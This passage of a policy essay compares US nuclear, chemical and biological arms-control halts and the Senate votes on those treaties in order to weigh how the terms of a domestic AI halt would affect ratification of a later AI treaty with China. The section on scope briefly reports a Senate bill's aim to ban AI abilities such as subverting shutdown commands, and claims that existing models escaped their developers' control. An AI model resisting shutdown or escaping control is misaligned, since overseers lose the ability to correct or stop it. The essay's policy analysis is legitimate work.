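One explanation is that senators preferred a moratorium, which they could end, to a permanent ban. International Information Programs reported two days after the vote that Republicans generally shared Thad Cochran's wish to keep the moratorium. John Warner, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, saw "no technical urgency" to resume tests. Robert Bennett of Utah presented the vote as a way to hold out for a better treaty. George W. Bush, then running for president, opposed the treaty and supported the moratorium. His administration still held both positions in 2002, according to Nagan and Slemmens.

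Most of the senators spoke after the vote, when allied governments were angry and Republicans had reason to make the result sound less drastic. Their statements show what they could accept, but may not show why they voted no. A more helpful remark came before the vote, in 1997, when Parachini predicted that Republicans seeking re-election would find it hard to explain both their opposition to a test ban and their eagerness to resume testing. With the moratorium in place, they could vote against a popular treaty without proposing or defending new tests. Their own voters supported the treaty too, with 80 percent of Republicans in favor in a June 1999 poll (Kimball (1999), in *How The US Senate Rejected CTBT Ratification*).

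Before the vote, Richard Lugar of Indiana gave different reasons for opposing the test ban treaty. He had managed the Senate's consideration of several arms treaties and had fought for the chemical weapons treaty, so party loyalty or dislike of treaties cannot easily explain his opposition. Lugar (1999), in *Statement by Senator Lugar (R-IN) in Opposition of the CTBT*, argued that the United States could not detect explosions below a few kilotons. An inspection would need the votes of 30 of the 51 countries on the treaty's council, whereas under the chemical weapons treaty an inspection went ahead unless members voted to stop it. He also doubted that computer simulations could replace tests in keeping old warheads reliable, since the programme might not be fully ready until 2010. He suggested a debate about resuming limited tests, so he did not seem satisfied with the moratorium.

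Poor verification, however, is an odd reason to prefer a moratorium to a treaty. Other countries could cheat during the US moratorium too, and the treaty would have added monitoring stations and at least some chance of an inspection. The objection makes more sense for a senator who wanted the United States to remain free to test in response.

The same is true of worries about the stockpile, because warheads age at the same rate whether a treaty or a president forbids testing. Defense Secretary William Cohen, who supported the treaty, said at a hearing that he would oppose even a unilateral moratorium without some way to check that the weapons were safe and reliable, in an exchange that appears in the Congressional Record. By this logic, a senator who was sure that the simulations would fail should have wanted to test immediately, but few asked for that.

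Their complaints were mostly about a permanent ban. Six former defence secretaries warned in a letter, quoted in the Congressional Record, that confidence in the weapons would decline "over the decades ahead". The Republican Policy Committee objected to a "permanent halt". The treaty allowed withdrawal, but Bob Smith of New Hampshire doubted that the country could catch up in time after leaving. Worry about the stockpile was therefore also a reason to prefer a moratorium, which does little harm while the weapons still work and preserves the choice to test if they stop working. A hawk could prefer a reversible AI halt to a treaty for much the same reason.

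Some opponents wanted less restraint than the moratorium imposed. An article that appeared in the Congressional Record during the debate urged Republicans to reject the treaty instead of postponing it. It argued that as long as a signed treaty awaited a decision, international law obliged the United States not to defeat the treaty's purpose, and the Clinton administration would not even prepare to test. The moratorium gave people who wanted the country free to test no reason to oppose the treaty.

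Party conflict explains part of the result, but the same president and majority leader, Clinton and Lott, had won 29 Republican votes for the chemical treaty only 30 months earlier. Relations had worsened since then because the House had impeached Clinton in December 1998. Lott had also angered conservatives by voting for the chemical treaty and did not want to anger them again. Kimball, who campaigned for the test ban, blamed Republican hostility to Clinton for much of the defeat, but also criticised Clinton for starting his own campaign too late.

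The 24 Republicans who asked for a delay are a rough upper limit on the Republican votes the treaty might have won after a calmer debate. If all of them had supported it, it would have received at least 68 votes, one more than it needed. But they included Lugar and Warner, who opposed the treaty on its merits, so more time would probably not have been enough to ratify it. A delay would have prevented its outright defeat and left it for a later Senate.

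The administration had also already given away its main concession, the $4.5 billion a year it was spending on the simulation programme, which mostly benefited the three nuclear weapons laboratories. In 1997 Parachini had expected this money to give the laboratories good reason to support the treaty. But they needed the programme under the moratorium too, and could expect the money even if the treaty failed. In October 1999 their directors told senators that the programme might not succeed. The next day they said they were confident in it if it had full support, but opponents had already begun to quote their doubts.

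The moratorium seems to have made it easier for senators to vote no, though they did so mainly because they had doubts about a permanent ban and were hostile to Clinton. By 1999 Russia, China, Britain and France had also stopped testing, so senators who rejected the treaty could expect its most important members to refrain from testing anyway. If the United States alone halted AI, senators could not expect China to hold back too, so the 1999 vote is less discouraging for an AI treaty than it may seem.

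### Comparing the four votes

| Treaty | What stopped first | Main opponents | Changes before the vote | Main concessions at home | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | All tests, 1958–61, then atmospheric tests | Teller and some senior military officers | The first halt collapsed, and the treaty left out underground tests | Four safeguards, including more underground tests | 80–19 |
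| Biological Weapons Convention, 1974 | The whole weapons programme, 1969 | The Joint Chiefs in 1969, almost nobody by 1974 | The United States destroyed its stocks | Limits on tear gas and herbicides | Unanimous |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Production, 1969–87 and from 1990 | Helms and three former defence secretaries | Destruction of stocks began, and a deadline approached | 28 conditions and the merger of the arms control agency | 74–26 |
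| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1999 | All tests, from 1992 | Kyl, Helms and six former defence secretaries | Republicans took the Senate, and India and Pakistan tested | Six safeguards and the simulation programme | 48–51 |

The Senate's votes correspond more closely to what the United States would lose by ratifying than to how long it had already held back. The biological weapons treaty took away almost nothing, and the 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests. The Senate approved the 1963 treaty three and a half months after Kennedy's pledge. It rejected the comprehensive test ban after a seven-year halt in testing, because that treaty would have permanently ended a practice that many senators thought the country might need again.

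The halts and the Senate votes may also have had the same causes. In *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Moore (1997) argued against the treaty but thought the United States had ended its chemical weapons programme because the public abhorred such weapons. That abhorrence would have helped the treaty in the Senate whether or not the halt came first. Similarly, the review that led Nixon to give up biological weapons would have made them easy to ban by treaty even if he had kept them until 1974.

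The effect of a halt is easiest to separate from the effect of the politics behind it when the people who imposed the halt have lost power by the time of the treaty vote. The test ban comes closest to such a case. A Democratic Congress imposed the halt, and a Republican Senate voted on the treaty. The halt was still in place, but too few of the new senators supported the treaty, and it failed. One case can't settle whether a halt helps ratification, especially when the vote came eight months after an impeachment trial. But it is a reason to doubt that an AI halt passed by one Congress would win treaty votes in the next.

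Looking only at halts that were followed by a Senate vote leaves out useful comparisons. The Senate approved the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles by 93 to 5, although the United States had not stopped deploying its own missiles beforehand. New START followed no comparable halt either. In 1991 Bush withdrew most short-range nuclear weapons from overseas, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps, but no treaty followed. A halt is evidently neither necessary for ratification nor certain to lead to a treaty.

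These cases also suggest that halts often fail to last. The United States resumed nuclear tests in 1961 after the Soviet Union did, and resumed making chemical weapons in 1987 after Congress changed its mind. Domestic politics ended only the second halt, after 18 years. A halt on AI would cost companies far more each year than the halt on chemical weapons did, so its opponents would have more reason to end it quickly.

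The largest difference is how much people value what they would give up. Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons added little to American power, whereas few people in Washington say that of AI. Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins is nearly the opposite. But Nixon also gave up biological weapons because, as he said in 1969, they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". *Biological warfare* points out that the American agents did not spread from person to person, so fears of a global plague did not fit the country's own arsenal. Senators who worry that people could lose control of advanced AI have a similar reason to doubt its military value, however capable it becomes. The Republican bill to require an emergency shutdown for advanced models suggests that at least one senator takes that danger seriously.

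## How the terms of a halt affect later ratification

When Congress halted nuclear tests in 1992, it also set how many could still take place, when they had to end, and what would happen if another country tested. A law halting AI would need similar terms, and each would make some groups more willing to ratify a later treaty and others less willing. Drafters will soon have a chance to choose these terms, because the Sanders–Casar bill expires with the current Congress in January 2027 and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), Democrats will then control both houses, but a bill would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house.

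### What the current proposals contain

The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules, after which developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026). No text of that ban seems to exist yet, so it is still unclear how it would treat other countries or how it would end.

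Dario Amodei's November outline would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations.

| Text | Other countries | How the restraint ends |
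|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | The United States would "pursue international agreements, allied coordination, and policies such as export controls" | The pause ends when a regulator "is up and running and has established clear rules", but the ban on superintelligence is permanent |
| November outline (Amodei) | "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" | Each wait ends after 60 to 90 days, unless an agency uses its discretion "to increase it substantially" |
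| Draft treaty (*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*) | Countries outside it "are denied such access", meaning access to powerful AI chips | "The Treaty shall be of unlimited duration", but members can leave on 12 months' notice |

Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the pause would end on the regulator's timetable, whether or not China had agreed to anything. A president could shorten the pause by appointing someone to write quick, weak rules, or extend it to allow more time for negotiations by letting the work drag on. To estimate how long the pause would last, senators would have to guess who would run the department.

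Amodei's waiting period would restrain companies much less. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. A limit that mild would probably attract few campaigns for repeal, but American companies would also lose little by being the only ones to obey it, so they would have little reason to want a treaty.

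### An end date

If a halt has an end date, its supporters rather than its opponents need 60 senators to end debate. A two-year halt lapses if 41 opponents block its renewal, while a halt with no end date stays in force if 41 supporters block its repeal.

Hawks are more likely to accept a halt that expires, but they can also wait for it to end instead of ratifying a treaty. Companies and lenders can wait too, and a fixed restart date would make it easier for them to plan. Safety campaigners would have to spend the negotiating period defending the halt.

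Some laws with end dates lapse, and others are renewed. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles for ten years. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a renewal of the ban to another gun bill, but then rejected that bill, and the ban lapsed in September. Congress repeatedly renewed a 1998 moratorium on taxing internet access, and made it permanent in 2016. Internet companies gained from the moratorium and lobbied to keep it. An AI halt looks more like the rifle ban, because the people it protects are not an organised industry.

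Leaving out an end date gives a moratorium only limited protection from repeal. The data-centre bill that Sanders introduced in March would require any later law ending the moratorium to do so expressly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. But one Congress cannot bind the next, and a later Congress could meet that requirement with a single sentence.

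Congress could also set an end date for the halt but extend it by six months if the president submitted a treaty. Opponents would then gain less by delaying the vote. Congress would have to allow only one extension, since a treaty can stay before the Senate for decades and a president could submit a hopeless one just to prolong the halt.

### A reciprocity clause

A reciprocity clause would strengthen the president's bargaining position with China. It would also attract hawks, because the United States could restart AI development if China raced ahead, and it might attract executives such as Amodei, who want other countries to slow down too. Safety campaigners would be the most likely to object, because the halt would depend on a judgement about a foreign government, which few outsiders could check.

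Lifland recommends a version of this policy without putting it in a statute. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate with China. The United States would resume research only if talks failed and the Chinese Communist Party "seems determined to race to superintelligence come what may", and it would then proceed as slowly as it could without losing. Hawks and safety campaigners could disagree, given the same evidence, about whether China seemed determined.

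Presidents have distorted such judgements before to suit other aims. From 1985, Pakistan could receive American aid only if the president certified each year that it did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush kept certifying this while Pakistan was helping to arm the Afghan resistance to the Soviet Union, despite growing evidence of a weapons programme. Bush stopped in 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan. A president eager to restart AI development could similarly declare, on weak evidence, that China was cheating.

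A halt that ends if officials find China in violation could also end by mistake. Suppose officials review China's conduct every three months and have a 5 percent chance each time of wrongly finding a violation. The chance of no such mistake in eight reviews is 0.95⁸, or about 66 percent. A halt meant to last until a treaty vote two years later would therefore have about a one in three chance of ending by mistake before the vote.

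Congress could reduce this danger by having the halt end on a publicly visible event, such as China's failure to sign a treaty by a certain date. But China could then keep the halt in force by signing, while secretly training models. Hawks would therefore want secret training to end the halt too, which would again require a disputed judgement.

Lawmakers can also attach conditions to something other than the halt. The March data-centre bill would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without laws protecting people from AI. China could then try to regain access to the chips by changing its laws, while the moratorium on American construction continued. But China already has many rules on AI, and American officials would have to decide whether those rules were good enough.

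### Scope and exemptions

A broad halt protects against more dangers but gives more people a reason to oppose it. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders announced that the bill would ban systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". The announcement also describes existing models that escaped their developers' control. Reason objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, so companies might be able to repair existing models instead of withdrawing them.

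If the bill also halted the use of existing models, it would hurt customers and start-ups that would lose nothing at first under a halt limited to new models. Its penalties, which include up to 20 years in prison and the forced dissolution of a company, would also make companies hostile.

Casar's narrower ban would leave nearly all current products legal, but it would still be difficult to draft. Amodei, in a passage that Lifland reproduces, calls recursive self-improvement "a broad spectrum of activities". The spectrum runs from using AI to write code that filters data, which companies have done for years, to a future model that might build its successor without human involvement. A ban on only the extreme case would restrain few companies now, so it might pass more easily and last longer.

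A halt on AI self-improvement could be harder to turn into a treaty than a halt on large training runs, though. Inspectors would find it harder to tell whether people or an AI system had designed a model than to spot a large training run, so hawks who doubt verification would probably like a treaty on self-improvement less.

Exempting defence work from a halt would win over some hawks and military chiefs, but it would make a treaty harder to negotiate. Laboratories that could not train models for civilian customers would compete for Pentagon contracts and then lobby to keep the exemption. A treaty that ended the exemption would take away something the companies and the armed services committees already had. China would also have reason to doubt that the United States had really stopped.

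Careless drafting could accidentally exempt the military. The sponsors' summary describes a ban on superintelligence that applies to every "person or entity", but American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute does not include the federal government. "Entity" might cover the Pentagon, but a law meant to restrain the Pentagon should name it. The draft treaty has no military exemption, though inspectors could treat sites differently according to their importance to national security.

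Exemptions for narrow tools, such as medical software, carry fewer risks. They give companies something to sell during the halt, so the companies have less reason to want repeal. But those companies could oppose a treaty that was stricter than the domestic law. Under the draft treaty, a permit to train a large medical model would need a two-thirds vote, or ten votes, on a 15-member international council. An American company that Congress had permanently exempted might prefer the domestic halt to the treaty.

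### Compensation

Compensation could calm workers and towns, as in Milan, but its effect on companies' and investors' support for a treaty depends on when the payments stop.

In the invented Senate, the 35 industry-aligned senators value no restraint at 10, a halt at home at 0, and a treaty at 5. Suppose compensation for the companies is worth 3 to them. The table shows how high *p*, the chance of repeal after the treaty fails, can be before they vote no.

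| When companies receive compensation | Industry-aligned senators ratify if *p* is below |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.50 |
| Only during the halt at home | 0.29 |
| During the halt and under the treaty | 0.71 |
| Only under the treaty | 0.80 |

Payments that end when the treaty takes effect make these senators less willing to ratify, because the payments make the halt at home easier for them to bear. Payments that begin only with the treaty help ratification most, but they leave companies angry during the halt, when opponents may be campaigning to repeal it. Paying during both the halt and the treaty therefore looks safer, although it costs more.

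In 2020, as part of its plan to end coal power, Germany promised RWE and LEAG about €4.35 billion for closing their lignite plants by set dates, and the companies gave up their right to sue. Congress could offer AI companies a similar deal, but covering their much larger losses in full would be far more expensive. Voters might also dislike paying some of the world's richest companies to stop doing something dangerous.

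### Instructions to negotiate and promises to vote

The Sanders–Casar bill would make it U.S. policy to seek international agreements, but the sponsors' summary lists no minimum terms or deadline. A president who opposed an agreement could comply by holding a few meetings. If Congress named its terms, such as equal limits and inspections of military sites, senators who had voted for them would find it harder to reject a treaty that met them. Chinese negotiators would also learn what Congress wanted. But the law might pass the Senate with 60 votes, while a treaty would need 67, so the law's terms would not show what the other seven senators would accept.

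Congress could also reassure Beijing by promising a quick yes-or-no vote on a later treaty, as the 1974 trade law did for trade agreements. Either house could later undo that promise, though, by changing its own procedures. When George W. Bush submitted a trade agreement with Colombia in April 2008, the House voted 224 to 195 to suspend the timetable for a vote, and Congress did not approve the agreement until 2011.

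Speed can also hurt a treaty, as it did the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999. Senators who feel rushed into approving foreign inspections are likely to vote no, so a useful promise would guarantee time for hearings as well as a final date.

Congress could also send senators to the talks. William McKinley put three senators on the delegation that negotiated peace with Spain in 1898, and the Senate approved the treaty with one vote to spare. Woodrow Wilson took no senators to Paris in 1919, and the Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles.

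In the 1970s the United States signed three nuclear treaties that the Senate had still not approved by January 1985. That month the Senate created a bipartisan Arms Control Observer Group, whose leaders included Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, to follow new nuclear talks in Geneva. The observers did not negotiate, but they met American and Soviet delegates and could warn the administration about terms that the Senate would reject. In 1988 the Senate easily approved the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, though Reagan's reputation as a hawk probably mattered more than the observers did.

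Senators who observe treaty negotiations can still oppose the treaty. Jon Kyl helped to lead the successor to the Senate's observer group and visited the New START negotiators in Geneva in 2009, but he voted against the treaty. For AI, the most useful observers would be undecided senators who are trusted on defence. If they were present while the two governments were still choosing inspection rules, the president could change a clause they objected to before both leaders signed the treaty.

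### A treaty with no earlier halt

A president could instead negotiate a treaty that would take effect only once both the United States and China had ratified it. American companies would lose nothing if the talks failed, and hawks could not accuse the president of halting AI without China. Both countries would stop at the same time, with the American lead intact.

In the invented example, China would sign such a treaty because its leaders prefer it to unlimited competition, but only 30 senators would vote for it. If a halt looked certain to last, the Senate would ratify the treaty, but China would no longer sign it. Halting first can therefore make China the obstacle to a treaty instead of the Senate.

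Negotiating first also takes time. The 1991 START treaty followed nine years of intermittent talks, according to the notes to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so he wants both an international agreement and a pause before it. Amodei thinks good safeguards can make the risks very small without stopping. He also thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. People who agree with Amodei can accept slow negotiations more easily than people who agree with Lifland.

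Without an earlier halt, senators would also have to accept the whole system at once. An earlier domestic law could at least have set up the regulator and penalties that the treaty requires. Under the draft treaty, governments would have 120 days to move large clusters of AI chips into monitored facilities. This would apply to any cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A majority of the 15-member council could tighten the training limits, and the United States would have one vote and no veto. A country would have to give up or disable its large clusters before leaving. Other members could still sabotage or attack its facilities if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. These terms would leave almost no freedom to restart for the hawks who want it.

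Congress could try to combine the two approaches by passing a halt that began only if China signed a treaty and the Senate then failed to approve it by a fixed date. If China refused to sign, the United States would not halt, so China's leaders would be choosing between the treaty and continued competition. Once China had signed, senators would be choosing between the treaty and a halt by the United States alone. In the invented example, China would sign, and the Senate would ratify if the halt was unlikely to be repealed.

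But the hawks would have to help pass this law, and they would see that it was designed to force their later vote. Companies might rush to train larger models before the date. China would also have a reason to sign the treaty and then hope the Senate rejected it, since the United States would then be bound by its own halt while China faced no limits.
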